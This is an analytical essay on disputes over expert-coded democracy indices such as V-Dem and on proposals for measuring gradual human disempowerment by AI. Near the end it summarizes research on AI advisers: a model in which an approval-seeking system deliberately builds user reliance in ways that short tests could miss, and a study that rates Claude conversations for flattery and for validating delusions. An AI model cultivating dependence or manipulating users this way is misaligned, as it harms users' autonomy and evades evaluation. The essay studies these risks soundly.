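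The critics therefore mainly target the scores. The sociologist Salvatore Babones, in *Inside the V-Dem Rankings*, argues that India's downgrade is due entirely to subjective expert ratings, and an NDTV commentary asked who appoints the experts and whether they follow an ideology. V-Dem does not dispute that the ratings are judgments. It wrote in its statement on the 2026 data that a considerable decline usually means that several experts, rating independently, saw a change for the worse. This is a good answer to the suspicion that one hostile expert could sharply lower a country's score, but it does not rule out a bias that most of the experts share.

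### Who speaks for the data

Responsibility for the labels is divided within V-Dem, but news reports usually attribute them to V-Dem as a whole. In 2026, for example, the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi wrote that "the research organisation" had classified India as an electoral autocracy.

V-Dem's Steering Committee, which speaks for the project, endorses the main democracy indices, including the EDI and LDI, but does not officially endorse the Regimes of the World typology. The yearly report carries a disclaimer that the views in it are those of its authors and not the official position of the project, the committee or the institute. Lindberg, who co-created the typology, edits the report and is one of V-Dem's five principal investigators. The other four write in their commentary that the breakpoints between categories are "arbitrary", and that countries in the same category may be quite different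 while countries in different categories may be quite similar. They also criticize the report for inflated language and too little attention to uncertainty.

The committee uses none of the four labels in its statement on the 2026 data. It reports the American scores with their intervals and says the level of democracy was relatively stable in the vast majority of countries over the past year. It agrees with Nord and colleagues that the American decline was by far the largest in the country's history. They put the United States back at its 1965 level, while the committee puts it in the range of its scores from the 1960s and 70s. The committee's wording fits the evidence better because the interval around the American LDI is too wide to single out one year.

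The cautious version can also mislead, because most gradual declines look like stability when only one year's changes are reported. Nord and colleagues look at longer periods, so they are more likely to draw attention to such declines.

### Labels or scores

The best argument for labels is that people understand and respond to them. The labels "electoral autocracy" and "Partly Free" caused a diplomatic dispute, but a Finance Ministry official is unlikely to write a document about a fall of 0.02 in an index. Some questions also require categories, such as how many democracies have broken down since 2000. Some cut-offs mark a real difference in kind, such as whether a country holds multiparty elections at all.

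The argument for publishing only scores and intervals is strongest where change is slow. A country's score can fall a long way without changing its category, as happened to the United States in Trump's first term, and another country can change category because of a revision too small to matter. Labels are also easier for governments to attack than the evidence is, as when Jaishankar dismissed the dichotomy between democracy and autocracy without discussing whether censorship had increased.

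Publishing the probability of each category would keep some of the advantages of both. Judged on the liberal component alone, the United States would have about an 80% chance of being an electoral democracy and a 20% chance of being a liberal one. Another option is to change a country's label only when its whole interval is past the cut-off. Under that rule, the United States would have kept its old label in 2025, and none of the six countries that moved between democracy and autocracy would have changed category. The drawback is that labels would change later, the same trade-off that V-Dem faces when it sets thresholds for episodes of decline.

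Labels for gradual disempowerment would be harder to justify than labels for democracy. Researchers can check whether a cut-off of 0.5 on the EDI sorts familiar democracies and autocracies plausibly. Nobody has seen a society that has lost its influence to AI, so researchers can't test a line between "empowered" and "disempowered" in the same way. Until they can, scores with intervals would be easier to defend, and anyone who adds labels should state who chose the cut-offs.

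## The dispute over coder bias

V-Dem's averages, episode dates and labels are all based on experts' ratings, so they would be wrong in the same direction if the experts had gradually become stricter. V-Dem's statistical model cannot correct for a change in standards that all coders share. Since 2023, political scientists have argued about whether this kind of change, called time-varying coder bias, explains the apparent worldwide decline of democracy.

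Little and Meng (2023) opened the debate with *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*. They accept that democracy has eroded in some countries, including Hungary and Venezuela, but doubt the claim of a major global decline because the evidence for it comes mostly from expert judgments. A political science journal published their article in 2024 with several replies, some by people who produce the indices.

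### Counting instead of judging

Little and Meng treat an indicator as objective if several qualified people with the same information would give the same answer. Whether the ruling party lost an election usually meets this standard, but whether the election was free and fair does not. They focus on elections because many undemocratic tactics, such as controlling the media or putting loyalists in charge of the vote count, are used to keep a government in office. If these tactics were spreading and working, ruling parties should be losing less often.

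Most of their data run from 1980 to about 2020:

| What they counted | Trend |
|---|---|
| How often the ruling party loses | Roughly level since the late 1990s |
| The winner's share of presidential votes and of seats in parliament | Generally falling since 1980 |
| Whether opposition parties can legally compete | Up in the 1990s, level since |
| Constitutional term limits | Level in recent decades |
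| Constitutional rules for dismissing or succeeding a leader | Slightly up |
| Attempts to evade term limits, 2000 to 2018 | No clear trend (60 serious attempts in 234 cases, of which 34 succeeded) |
| Journalists in jail for their work | Up since about 2000 |
| Journalists killed for their work | Down since about 2008 |

Only the figure for jailed journalists clearly got worse. Little and Meng also averaged twelve indicators into an index, which rose steeply at the end of the Cold War and more slowly after 2000. In 2020 it was near its peak, while the V-Dem and Freedom House averages had slipped. When they weighted countries by population, their index fell from about 2018, but most of that fall disappeared when they left out India and China.

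### Stricter coders or subtler leaders

Little and Meng built two small formal models to explain why the counts and the expert ratings diverge. In the first, all coders receive the same shock to the information they rely on, such as a surge of news about backsliding. The result fits in one line:

Δs = Δd + Δb

Here Δ means "change in", *s* is the average published score, *d* is the true level of democracy, and *b* is the bias that all coders share, which becomes more negative as they grow stricter. If the average score falls by 0.04, democracy may have declined by 0.04, stricter standards may have lowered the score by that much, or both may have contributed. The scores give only the left side of the equation, so they cannot show which explanation is correct.

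The shared bias could have grown for several reasons. Phones and social media make abuses easier to detect and publicize, so coders may hear about more of them even if governments commit no more than before. Coders may also take the same behavior more seriously than they once did. Experts who worry about democracy in the United States may tend to see similar problems in the country they rate, and the people who volunteer for this work may be the most worried. Coders could try to correct for these influences, but research on other topics shows that even well-informed people adjust badly when they see an unrepresentative selection of cases.

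In the second model, leaders choose between blatant and subtle violations. If the penalty for getting caught rises, or if leaders become more skilled at subtle methods, they will stop banning parties and start pressuring newspaper owners. Experts may notice this pressure, but a count of banned parties will not include it. Little and Meng find this plausible but doubt that it explains the whole gap. A higher penalty should also reduce the total number of violations, and more skillful methods should bring leaders more and larger victories, which the election data do not show.

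They say they cannot rule out a major decline that takes judgment to detect. They conclude that the existing evidence does not justify the claim that such a decline is happening, and that the burden of proof lies with those who make it.

### What election results can detect

This argument works only if election results would reveal a decline of the size that V-Dem reports. Knutsen, Marquardt and eight colleagues, including leaders of V-Dem, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They count 32 countries where the EDI fell significantly between 2012 and 2022. Suppose that ruling parties in 180 countries normally lose one election in three, and that 32 of those governments make elections unfair enough to halve the opposition's chances of winning. The worldwide rate of defeat would fall only from 33% to about 30%. With 180 elections, luck alone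 typically moves the rate by three or four points, which would hide this decline. If governments in half the countries did the same, the rate would drop to 25%, which would be much easier to see. The level trend in defeats is therefore evidence against a worldwide collapse of democracy, but hardly any evidence against the more modest decline in the expert indices.

Election results also depend on how popular a government is. Little and Meng acknowledge that leaders may have governed worse in recent years and used more undemocratic tactics to protect themselves, leaving the rate of defeat unchanged, though they know of no evidence for this. The two can coincide, as in Hungary, where Fidesz lost in 2026 under election rules it had written to favor the largest party. That loss would be counted like any other defeat.

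Knutsen and colleagues mainly argue that the objective index measures something other than democracy. They found that its correlation with the EDI is 0.56 for countries with an EDI below 0.4, but only 0.16 for those at 0.4 or above. Some individual scores are also implausible. China has a perfect 1.00 from 1982 to 2017, then drops to 0.75 because it abolished presidential term limits. Türkiye's best score, 0.95, is for 1980, the year of a military coup.

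Little and Meng answered these criticisms in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They had warned readers not to use the index for single countries and had meant it only to summarize worldwide trends. But many of the errors point in the same direction, so they don't cancel out in a worldwide average as random errors largely would. One indicator rates legislative elections on seven levels, and a country reaches the top level if several parties win seats and the largest gets less than 75% of them. Fidesz's two-thirds majority in 2010 would have left Hungary at the top level. An indicator whose top level is this easy to reach misses the early part of a decline in every country.

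The index also has large gaps. According to Knutsen and colleagues, 43% of its yearly country entries lack at least a quarter of the indicators, and the gaps are more common where the EDI has been falling. They conclude that the index is biased against finding backsliding. Their reasoning is partly circular because it uses the EDI, whose accuracy is in dispute, to identify where democracy declined.

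Both sides also argued over the word "objective". *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* (2025) summarizes the trade-off in Little and Meng's position, which is that expert coders can cover a much wider variety of information but have more room for subjective bias. Knutsen and colleagues reply that counting takes judgment too. In one of the election datasets that Little and Meng used, two people coding the same case agreed 83% of the time on average, and only 58% of the time on some questions. Coders can also agree and still be wrong. If the rule were to call a country democratic whenever its official name includes the word "democratic", all coders would get the same result, but they would classify North Korea as a democracy.

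Little and Meng found this puzzling coming from V-Dem, which itself separates factual variables from expert-coded ones and treats only the expert-coded ones as uncertain. The difference is one of degree, but it matters for this dispute. People who code election results can make mistakes, but there is no obvious reason for them to make more when newspapers write more about democracy.

Objective indicators can drift in other ways. One way to detect election fraud is to look for unnatural patterns in the second digits of official vote counts. Once researchers had published this method, officials who invent results had a reason to choose their digits more carefully, so the same amount of fraud could leave fewer traces.

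### Predicting scores from observable facts

*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, 2024) replaces equal weighting of indicators with machine learning. Its model learns how observable facts translated into expert scores before backsliding became a concern.

They collected 26 observable indicators for 167 countries, such as parties' seat shares and whether power had changed hands. Using only data from before 2000, they trained a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to reproduce each index from these indicators alone. The model then predicted the scores from 2000 on, without any input from coders of that period. If the decline came entirely from stricter coding, the predicted scores should not fall.

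The table shows the averages for selected years, with both indices on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | 2012 | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDI, published | 0.531 | 0.521 | 0.494 |
| EDI, predicted | 0.533 | 0.553 | 0.542 |
| Freedom House, published | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.526 |
| Freedom House, predicted | 0.633 | 0.652 | 0.641 |

The predicted EDI falls after 2017, but only by about 0.01, which is within its margin of error. The published EDI starts to fall in 2013 and is nearly 0.04 lower by 2022. Moving the end of the training period to 2005 or 2010 hardly changed the results. For Polity, a third index, the predicted scores closely match the published ones, which end in 2018.

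The gap between the two EDI series has the same two possible explanations as before. Coders may have become stricter, or the link between observable facts and democracy may have weakened because governments learned to control the press while still holding contested elections. In the second case, a model trained on twentieth-century data would predict scores that are too high even if the coders' standards had never changed.

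For most countries, the predicted change is close to the published one. The model's predictions are clearly more favorable than V-Dem's scores for a limited group of countries that includes Albania, Egypt, Hungary, India, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Türkiye. If every coder had become stricter by the same amount, the gap should be spread more evenly across countries.

Freedom House's published scores differ much more from the predictions. They have fallen since 2006, while the predicted scores kept rising until 2017, and by 2022 the gap was 0.115. Weitzel and colleagues note that Freedom House reworded several questions and its coding guidelines for the 2006 edition and increased its analysts from 14 to 23. These changes could have lowered the scores even if democracy had not declined. In its reply to Little and Meng, *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, Freedom House instead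 attributes the difference to the wider range of indicators it uses. That may be part of the reason, but V-Dem's EDI also covers expression and association, and its average did not start to fall until seven years after Freedom House's did. The change in procedure therefore remains a serious possible explanation for the early part of Freedom House's decline.

This method would be hard to apply to gradual disempowerment. Weitzel and colleagues could train their model on ratings from before 2000 because the indices already existed when the idea of backsliding became popular. Nobody has comparable ratings of human influence from before the public began to worry about AI. Experts could rate earlier years now, but they would do so with today's concerns in mind.

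### Looking for drift in the ratings

Knutsen and colleagues also searched V-Dem's own data for signs that coders had grown more pessimistic. They reasoned that if coders had become stricter in general, scores should have fallen everywhere. But between 2012 and 2022, the EDI fell significantly in 32 countries, rose significantly in 11, and did not change significantly in more than 100. Where democracy declined, ratings of censorship and of repression of civil society fell most often, and ratings of vote buying and election management fell least often.

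This is good evidence against a large general shift, but a small one could produce similar counts. Suppose that 20 countries truly lose 0.12 and 20 truly gain 0.12, and that only changes of at least 0.10 count as significant. If coders everywhere become stricter and score countries 0.04 lower, the losses appear to be 0.16 and the gains 0.08. The tally then shows 20 declines and no improvements. Unchanged countries appear to lose 0.04, which is too little to count.

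Another test relied on V-Dem letting returning coders revise their earlier ratings, since coders who had grown more pessimistic might lower some of them. Knutsen and colleagues compared the 2019 and 2023 releases on the 23 expert-coded indicators in the EDI. Fewer than 1.4% of experts had changed their scores for any indicator, and the changes did not lean toward pessimism. But this result fits Little and Meng's account just as well, because coders create an artificial decline when they judge the new year by a stricter standard and leave their earlier ratings unchanged. If they lowered their ratings for every year by the same amount, they would create no decline.

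The researchers then checked whether countries' yearly changes had become more alike, as they might if a shared mood were affecting all the scores. If anything, the changes had become less alike. However, measures of spread cannot detect the simplest form of shared bias, which shifts every country's change by the same amount. If three countries change by −0.02, 0 and +0.02, and stricter coders take 0.01 off each, the changes become −0.03, −0.01 and +0.01, and the distances between them stay the same. The average yearly change would reveal such a shift, and the researchers found that this average was tiny. But a drop of only 0.004 a year would add up to 0.04 over ten years, about the size of the whole decline in dispute.

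The timing of the decline is more informative. Knutsen and colleagues point out that ten-year declines in the EDI became more common from about 2000, years before the surge in academic writing about backsliding. In the figures Little and Meng collected on press coverage, recorded reports of backsliding events peaked in 2019 and then dropped rapidly, and the *New York Times* used the terms "democratic backsliding" and "democratic erosion" less in 2021 than in 2020. If coders were simply following the volume of news, their ratings should have recovered a little, but the average EDI fell from 0.517 in 2019 to 0.494 in 2022. Bias is still possible, because coders who have adopted a stricter standard may keep it after coverage declines.

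### Testing the experts themselves

Other researchers studied the people who give the ratings. Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, used surveys by Bright Line Watch, a group that has asked American political scientists about US democracy since 2017. They looked for experts who ought to be unusually gloomy if immersion in the subject causes bias:

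- Political scientists who answered many of the surveys rated US democracy about the same as those who answered only one.
- In October 2022, those who did not use Twitter gave US democracy 65 points out of 100 on average. Those who used it without posting regularly about American democracy gave 68, and those who posted about it at least weekly gave 66.
- Experts whom V-Dem had invited to be coders rated 12 of 13 countries higher than uninvited experts did, although only 60 of the 544 respondents had received an invitation.

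These results make it unlikely that V-Dem's coders are especially pessimistic compared with other political scientists. The results cannot show whether political scientists in general have become stricter, because a shift shared by all of them would not change the differences between groups. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their surveys began only after the supposed bias had begun. They also compared the experts with the American public, which consistently rated US democracy about 10 points lower. That counts against the idea that experts are more alarmed than everyone else, although both groups see much of the same news.

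Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) came closer to a direct test in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*. They added a short survey to V-Dem's 2024 coding round, and 334 coders, about a fifth of those eligible, completed it. Of these, 88% thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. Coders who were gloomier about the world also tended to be gloomier about the country they knew best, but this does not show which opinion caused the other, since an expert on Hungary may well generalize from Hungary to the world.

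To find out, the researchers varied the order of the questions at random. About half of the coders answered a question about global democracy before questions about their own country, and the rest answered it afterwards. If thinking about global decline makes coders more pessimistic about their own country, the first group should give lower answers. All answers were on a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement):

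| Question about the coder's own country | Global question last | Global question first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has democracy improved or declined? | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Have restaurants improved or declined? | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

The restaurant question tested whether pessimism about democracy spreads to an unrelated subject. Oddly, it did, while the effect on answers about democracy was not statistically significant. Marquardt and colleagues infer that experts can keep different trends apart when they judge their own field. But the interval for democracy includes −0.08, the size of the restaurant effect, so the experiment was not precise enough to rule out an equally large effect on democracy. A single reminder is also a weak substitute for years of alarming news, especially for people who mostly believed in the decline already.

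Some researchers have considered replacing the experts with AI models. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, asked two models from 2024 to answer 53 of V-Dem's questions about 171 countries, for less than €150. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave lower ratings than V-Dem in about 80% of countries, by 0.28 points on average. Meta's Llama-3.1 gave higher ratings in 97% of countries, by 0.5 points. Both models' ratings were close to V-Dem's where human coders agreed with one another, and differed most where the coders disagreed.

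An AI model could rate every year by the same standard only if it never changed, and companies replace their models often. If an index switched from Llama-3.1 to GPT-4o, its average rating would fall by nearly 0.8 points. Language models also learn from news and scholarship, so they may absorb the same changes in attitude as human coders.

### How large a shared bias could be

In their 2024 rejoinder, Little and Meng praised the tests by Knutsen and colleagues and by Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, but correctly observed that neither group had directly examined a shift shared by all coders. They also noted that nobody had disputed their finding that electoral competition has not declined, and asked why leaders who have supposedly weakened people's rights are not staying in power longer. They mention one possible answer, that voters punish such leaders. They also criticized Weitzel and colleagues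 for treating changes within the margin of error as support for backsliding. That criticism is fair, but it applies to their own work too. They concede that they examined global averages without discussing uncertainty, and a flat trend in noisy data is weak evidence that nothing changed.

No test settles whether a shared bias exists, but two of the studies contain enough information to estimate how large it might be. The following calculations appear in neither study.

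The first estimate of coder bias compares published scores with predicted ones. Between 2012 and 2022 the published EDI fell by 0.037, while the score that Weitzel and colleagues predicted from observable facts rose by 0.009. If stricter coding caused the entire difference, it lowered scores by about 0.046 over the decade. The bias was smaller if governments also began undermining democracy in subtler ways that the observable facts miss.

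The second estimate uses the link between coders' general pessimism and their ratings. Marquardt and colleagues compared coders' ratings of the same country for 2012 and 2023 on the indicators in the Liberal Democracy Index. A coder who saw a substantial global improvement recorded a change 0.09 higher than one who saw a substantial global decline, on a scale where a full shift from best to worst is 1. Coders' average view of the global trend was 0.18 on a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), where 0.5 is neutral. Pessimism could therefore have lowered the average rating by about 0.09 × (0.5 − 0.18), or 0.03.

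Marquardt and colleagues call the relationship small, and it is small compared with the differences between countries. But the average change in the ratings they analyzed was also −0.03. If the correlation came entirely from pessimism affecting the ratings, pessimism could account for the whole average decline. It probably accounts for less, since coders' knowledge of their own countries also shapes their view of the world. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out any rise in strictness that optimists and pessimists share.

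Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that a shared bias of 0.03 to 0.05 over ten years could explain most or all of the fall in the equally weighted world average up to 2022, though not a large decline in a single country. An episode of decline requires a fall of 0.01 in the first year and 0.10 in total, and a bias of 0.046 spread evenly over a decade is less than half of either threshold. It could still affect borderline cases, since a country that really lost 0.06 might appear to have lost 0.10. Counts of declining countries and of autocracies are therefore less reliable than the finding that democracy in Hungary or India has declined substantially.

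Some familiar suspicions about bias matter little for this question, because a constant bias cannot create a trend. V-Dem found that domestic coders tend to be harsher than foreign ones. Bush and Platas (2024), in *National Identity and Democracy Ratings*, found the opposite in Uganda, where local experts rated the country as significantly more democratic than foreign experts did. Either tendency could make a country's score too high or too low, but it would produce a false decline only if the mix of coders changed. Freedom House has also long been accused of favoring U.S. allies. Such favoritism would make comparisons between allies and other countries unfair, but it would make the world average fall only if the favoritism weakened.

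The evidence is least informative about a bias that affects only some countries. Coders for Hungary, India and the Philippines have read far more about backsliding at home than coders for most other countries, and these are among the countries where V-Dem's scores fall furthest below the predictions. They are also where one would expect governments to use subtle methods, so either coder bias or real backsliding could produce this pattern. More facts about those methods would help to distinguish the two. Little and Meng suggest asking experts for figures such as the share of the media that the state owns. If such figures worsened along with the ratings, bias would be a less likely explanation.

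### The American score for 2025

Coder bias is most concerning for the United States, whose LDI fell by 0.18 in one year. Coders becoming stricter worldwide cannot explain this drop, because the world average fell by only 0.002, and the United States accounts for about half of that. A bias limited to experts on the United States would be enough to explain the drop.

Some evidence makes such a bias plausible. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues compared how experts and party supporters judged 30 aspects of American democracy. The experts' answers correlated steadily with those of Democrats, at about 0.80, and diverged sharply from those of Republicans after 2019. After the 2020 election, which the Democrats won, experts worried less about the use of government agencies against political opponents. They may have been responding to real changes, but leniency toward a Democratic president would produce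 the same pattern. In that case, they would also have judged a Republican president more harshly in 2025.

Other experts have also lowered their ratings. In October 2022, Bright Line Watch's average ratings of the United States were between 65 and 68 out of 100. In a later survey, experts rated the country about halfway between dictatorship and ideal democracy, as Strength In Numbers reported in *Experts now rate the U.S. as a "mixed" or "illiberal" democracy*. Bright Line Watch typically surveys between 500 and 1,000 political scientists, so it is unlikely that a handful of unusually harsh coders produced V-Dem's lower rating. The surveys don't rule out a bias common to the profession, since both groups of experts belong to it.

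The executive orders, withheld funds and small number of House votes that Freedom House cited do not depend on the coders' mood, and they also support V-Dem's finding that Congress became a weaker check on the president. But they do not show whether V-Dem's rating for investigating the executive should have dropped by 1.4 points, as it did, or by 0.8. The decline in American democracy is therefore much more certain than its size.

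## Existing proposals for measuring disempowerment

Research on gradual disempowerment has produced little data comparable to the decades of democracy scores that political scientists can examine for bias. Most of the work so far consists of suggested metrics and formal models. The main exception is a study that rated real conversations with an AI assistant.

### The trouble with counting use

The easiest approach is to measure AI adoption, for example by the share of companies that use AI or the number of people who talk to a chatbot each week. These measures cannot show whether people have lost influence, because the same amount of use can leave people with more influence or less.

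Suppose two city councils run every planning application through the same AI system. In one, planners use the time they save to visit sites, and they overrule the system when they disagree with it. In the other, planners follow every recommendation. Both councils use AI for 100% of applications, but only the second has handed over its decisions.

Individuals differ in the same way. At RAND, an American non-profit research organization, Benjamin Boudreaux studies how AI could erode people's capacity to make decisions. Yet in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), he says that AI has increased his own agency in many ways, because he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to make.

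Adoption data are still useful because low adoption limits how much control people can have lost to AI. For example, if a council uses no AI in planning, its planners cannot have handed their decisions to it. High adoption only indicates where researchers should check for a loss of control.

### Metrics for the economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues suggest metrics for each of the three systems they discuss. They collected no data and don't set a scale or say who should do the scoring. The table lists most of their metrics. The last column, which is not from their paper, gives a case in which the metric could rise without any loss of influence.

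| System | Proposed metric | How it could rise harmlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labor and capital | An architect designs twice as many houses with AI and still makes the decisions |
| Economy | Share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI | Owners set the goals and can easily take the decisions back |
| Economy | AI spending that nobody supervises | A system reorders office supplies within a fixed budget |
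| Culture | Share of widely consumed content created primarily by AI | Readers get machine translations of books they chose themselves |
| Culture | How common and how deep relationships between people and AI are | A shy person practices conversation before meeting people |
| State | Complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can understand it | Laws get longer, but AI makes them easier to follow |
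| State | Role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and security | A court uses AI to transcribe hearings |

Most of these proposals measure AI adoption or something close to it. The share of corporate decisions made primarily by AI is better than the others because it measures who decides, but someone would have to judge what "primarily" means. If an AI system ranks 200 job applicants and a manager interviews the top five, the manager makes the final choice, but the system has already rejected 195 people.

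Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring how effectively democratic mechanisms influence outcomes. This is the only item on their list that directly concerns influence, and it is one of the hardest to score, because a coder has to judge what the government would have done if the vote had gone the other way. Freedom House already asks a similar question, whether elected officials determine government policy, and its analysts gave the United States half the available points on it for 2025. Their reasons did not involve AI, so a low score on such a question would not show that AI was the cause.

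Single metrics could also miss how one loss of human influence leads to another. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want researchers to track AI's role in activities such as lobbying and financial regulation, which turn power in one system into power in another.

### Who can still decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A minimal coalition is one that would lose this power if any member left. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

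An invented council of five that decides by majority vote shows what these metrics pick up. Any three members can decide, so there are ten minimal coalitions. Now suppose the council gives its seats to AI systems one at a time:

| Human seats | AI seats | Minimal coalitions with only humans | Mixed | Only AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
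| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

A minimal coalition always has three members here, so the useful information is in who belongs to it, not in its size. The first AI seat leaves humans with 80% of the seats but removes six of the ten coalitions in which they can decide on their own.

A change in the rules can matter more than a change in seats. Suppose the council's one AI member must certify that each plan meets the building code. The four humans can no longer approve anything without it, even if they all agree. The number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to six, and the AI belongs to all six.

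Moon and Boudreaux distinguish three ways for AI to reduce human agency. Humans can lose their decision-making roles, AI systems can gain such roles, or AI systems can control the agenda by choosing which options people see. Agenda control is the hardest to notice. If an AI system cuts twenty designs for a new library to three before an all-human council votes, all ten human coalitions can still choose among the three, but none can choose any of the other seventeen. Counting votes would not reveal this, so detecting it requires a record of the options the system removed.

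In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. That description also fits a jury of twelve that must be unanimous, since only the whole jury can reach a verdict. We therefore cannot use it to identify a loss of human agency without also knowing who is in the coalition.

These metrics measure power rather than use, so they largely avoid the adoption objection. But they could not distinguish the two planning departments if researchers identified the coalitions from the written rules, because planners in both departments have the right to overrule the system. Researchers would have to find out who decides in practice, as V-Dem's coders do.

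Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system is authorized to make. A low override rate can mean either that the system is accurate or that people have stopped checking it. If a system is right 90% of the time, a person who catches every mistake overrides it in 10% of cases. If its accuracy improves to 98%, the same person overrides it in only 2% of cases, and someone who has stopped reading the recommendations might have a rate just as low. Inserting known errors and counting how many each person catches would distinguish the two.

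The metrics have not yet produced scores for real institutions. RAND reports that Boudreaux and his colleagues are now developing "agency audits", which would assess how each new AI model could affect human decision-making.

Moon and Boudreaux also recommend checking whether an organization could put people back in charge, which requires keeping the necessary expertise. Sienicki and Sienicki explain why this needs a separate score. They represent the current level of human agency on a scale from 0 to 1 and treat the probability of permanently losing it as another quantity, because a society at 0.4 that could easily change course may be safer than one at 0.7 that no longer can. They offer the scale as conceptual shorthand and give no procedure for scoring a real society.

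### One person and an adviser

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models one person who takes advice from an AI system. The system can only talk, so the person is always free to ignore it. The model tracks ε, the share of the person's behavior that follows the advice:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) εₜ + η (1 − εₜ)

Here η is how much each message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice 1% of the time after one message and about 63% of the time after a hundred.

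Greater reliance is not automatically a loss. Oberman's index compares what the person could have achieved without the AI with what they can achieve now, judged by the goals they started with. It has three parts:

Disempowerment = past damage + lost guarantee − credit for good advice

Past damage means that earlier advice has left the person worse off, for example without their savings. The lost guarantee is what they could secure alone minus what they could still secure if the AI gave the worst possible advice. The credit is for advice that turns out better than this worst case.

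Suppose a driver's own routes are worth 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the driver follows an AI system's directions 30% of the time. Good directions are worth 1 and bad ones 0, and there is no past damage:

| | Good directions | Bad directions |
|---|---|---|
| Value without the AI | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Value guaranteed whatever the AI recommends | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Value the driver actually gets | 0.72 | 0.42 |
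| Lost guarantee | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Credit for good advice | 0.30 | 0 |
| Disempowerment | −0.12 | 0.18 |

An adoption measure would be 30% in both columns, while the index is negative for the driver who gains and positive for the driver who loses. This completely answers the adoption objection in theory, but calculating the index requires facts that are very hard to observe, such as how well someone would have done without the AI. Oberman does not calculate it for any real person.

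In Oberman's model, a driver either follows the directions or takes the route they would have taken anyway. The model therefore also leaves out drawing information from advice, which may be the most empowering way to use it. For example, a driver might see an unexpected turn in the directions, guess that there is traffic ahead, and pick a third route. Oberman leaves changes in what people want and the loss of skills they no longer practice for future work.

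Oberman's main result is that whether a system benefits from building a user's reliance depends on how long the relationship lasts. Suppose a system aims to maximize the user's approval, and users who rely on it approve of it more. A message that builds reliance lowers approval now but raises it by more later, if the relationship lasts long enough. In Oberman's numerical example, the best strategy includes building reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not in sessions of fifteen. With the same numbers and no limit on the session, his formulas imply that the system would keep building reliance for 64 rounds, until the person followed about 47% of its advice. If real systems behave at all like this, tests at launch or in short sessions could miss the behavior.

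### Rating real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, rated 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They sampled the conversations at random from the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could falsely convince this person that the land is scrub, pressure them into caring less about nature, or draft a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think.

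This definition explicitly does not equate heavier AI use with less power. Someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill, but Sharma and colleagues do not count that as disempowerment. They count deference as disempowerment only when it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or actions that conflict with the person's values.

A transcript rarely reveals someone's authentic values. The researchers therefore mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation creates an opening for one of the three kinds of harm. They compare this to a visit to the doctor. Doctors control access to medicine and shape what patients believe about their own health, so the potential is there, but a good doctor doesn't disempower anyone. Each conversation gets one of four ratings for each kind of potential:

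| Rating | Distorted beliefs | Distorted value judgments | Distorted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The AI is accurate and corrects misunderstandings | The AI helps users clarify their own values | Users keep full control |
| Mild | The AI flatters users or lets small errors pass | Users occasionally ask for its opinion on values | Users ask for input on minor decisions |
| Moderate | The AI validates questionable beliefs | Users regularly let it judge right and wrong | Users regularly hand over some significant decisions |
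| Severe | The AI confirms delusions or invents information | Users systematically leave moral judgment to it | Users hand over many decisions in different areas of life |

The scale for beliefs mainly rates what the AI does. The scales for value judgments and actions depend much more on how often users delegate, so they partly bring back the problem the definition avoids. Someone who regularly asks Claude what to do, gets good advice and never regrets it could still get a moderate rating for actions.

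A side experiment with invented conversations shows how small the difference can be between a reply that supports disempowerment and one that avoids it. An exhausted user who has not eaten asks the AI to "just decide for me". An automated grader classified a reply that orders the user to stop working and eat as supporting disempowerment. It classified another reply, which gives much the same advice but returns the decision to the user, as avoiding it. The distinction makes sense if the user keeps making such requests, but it is hard to see what the user loses by being told once to eat.

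### How far to trust the ratings

To protect privacy, no human read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. Besides the three kinds of potential, it rated four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability.

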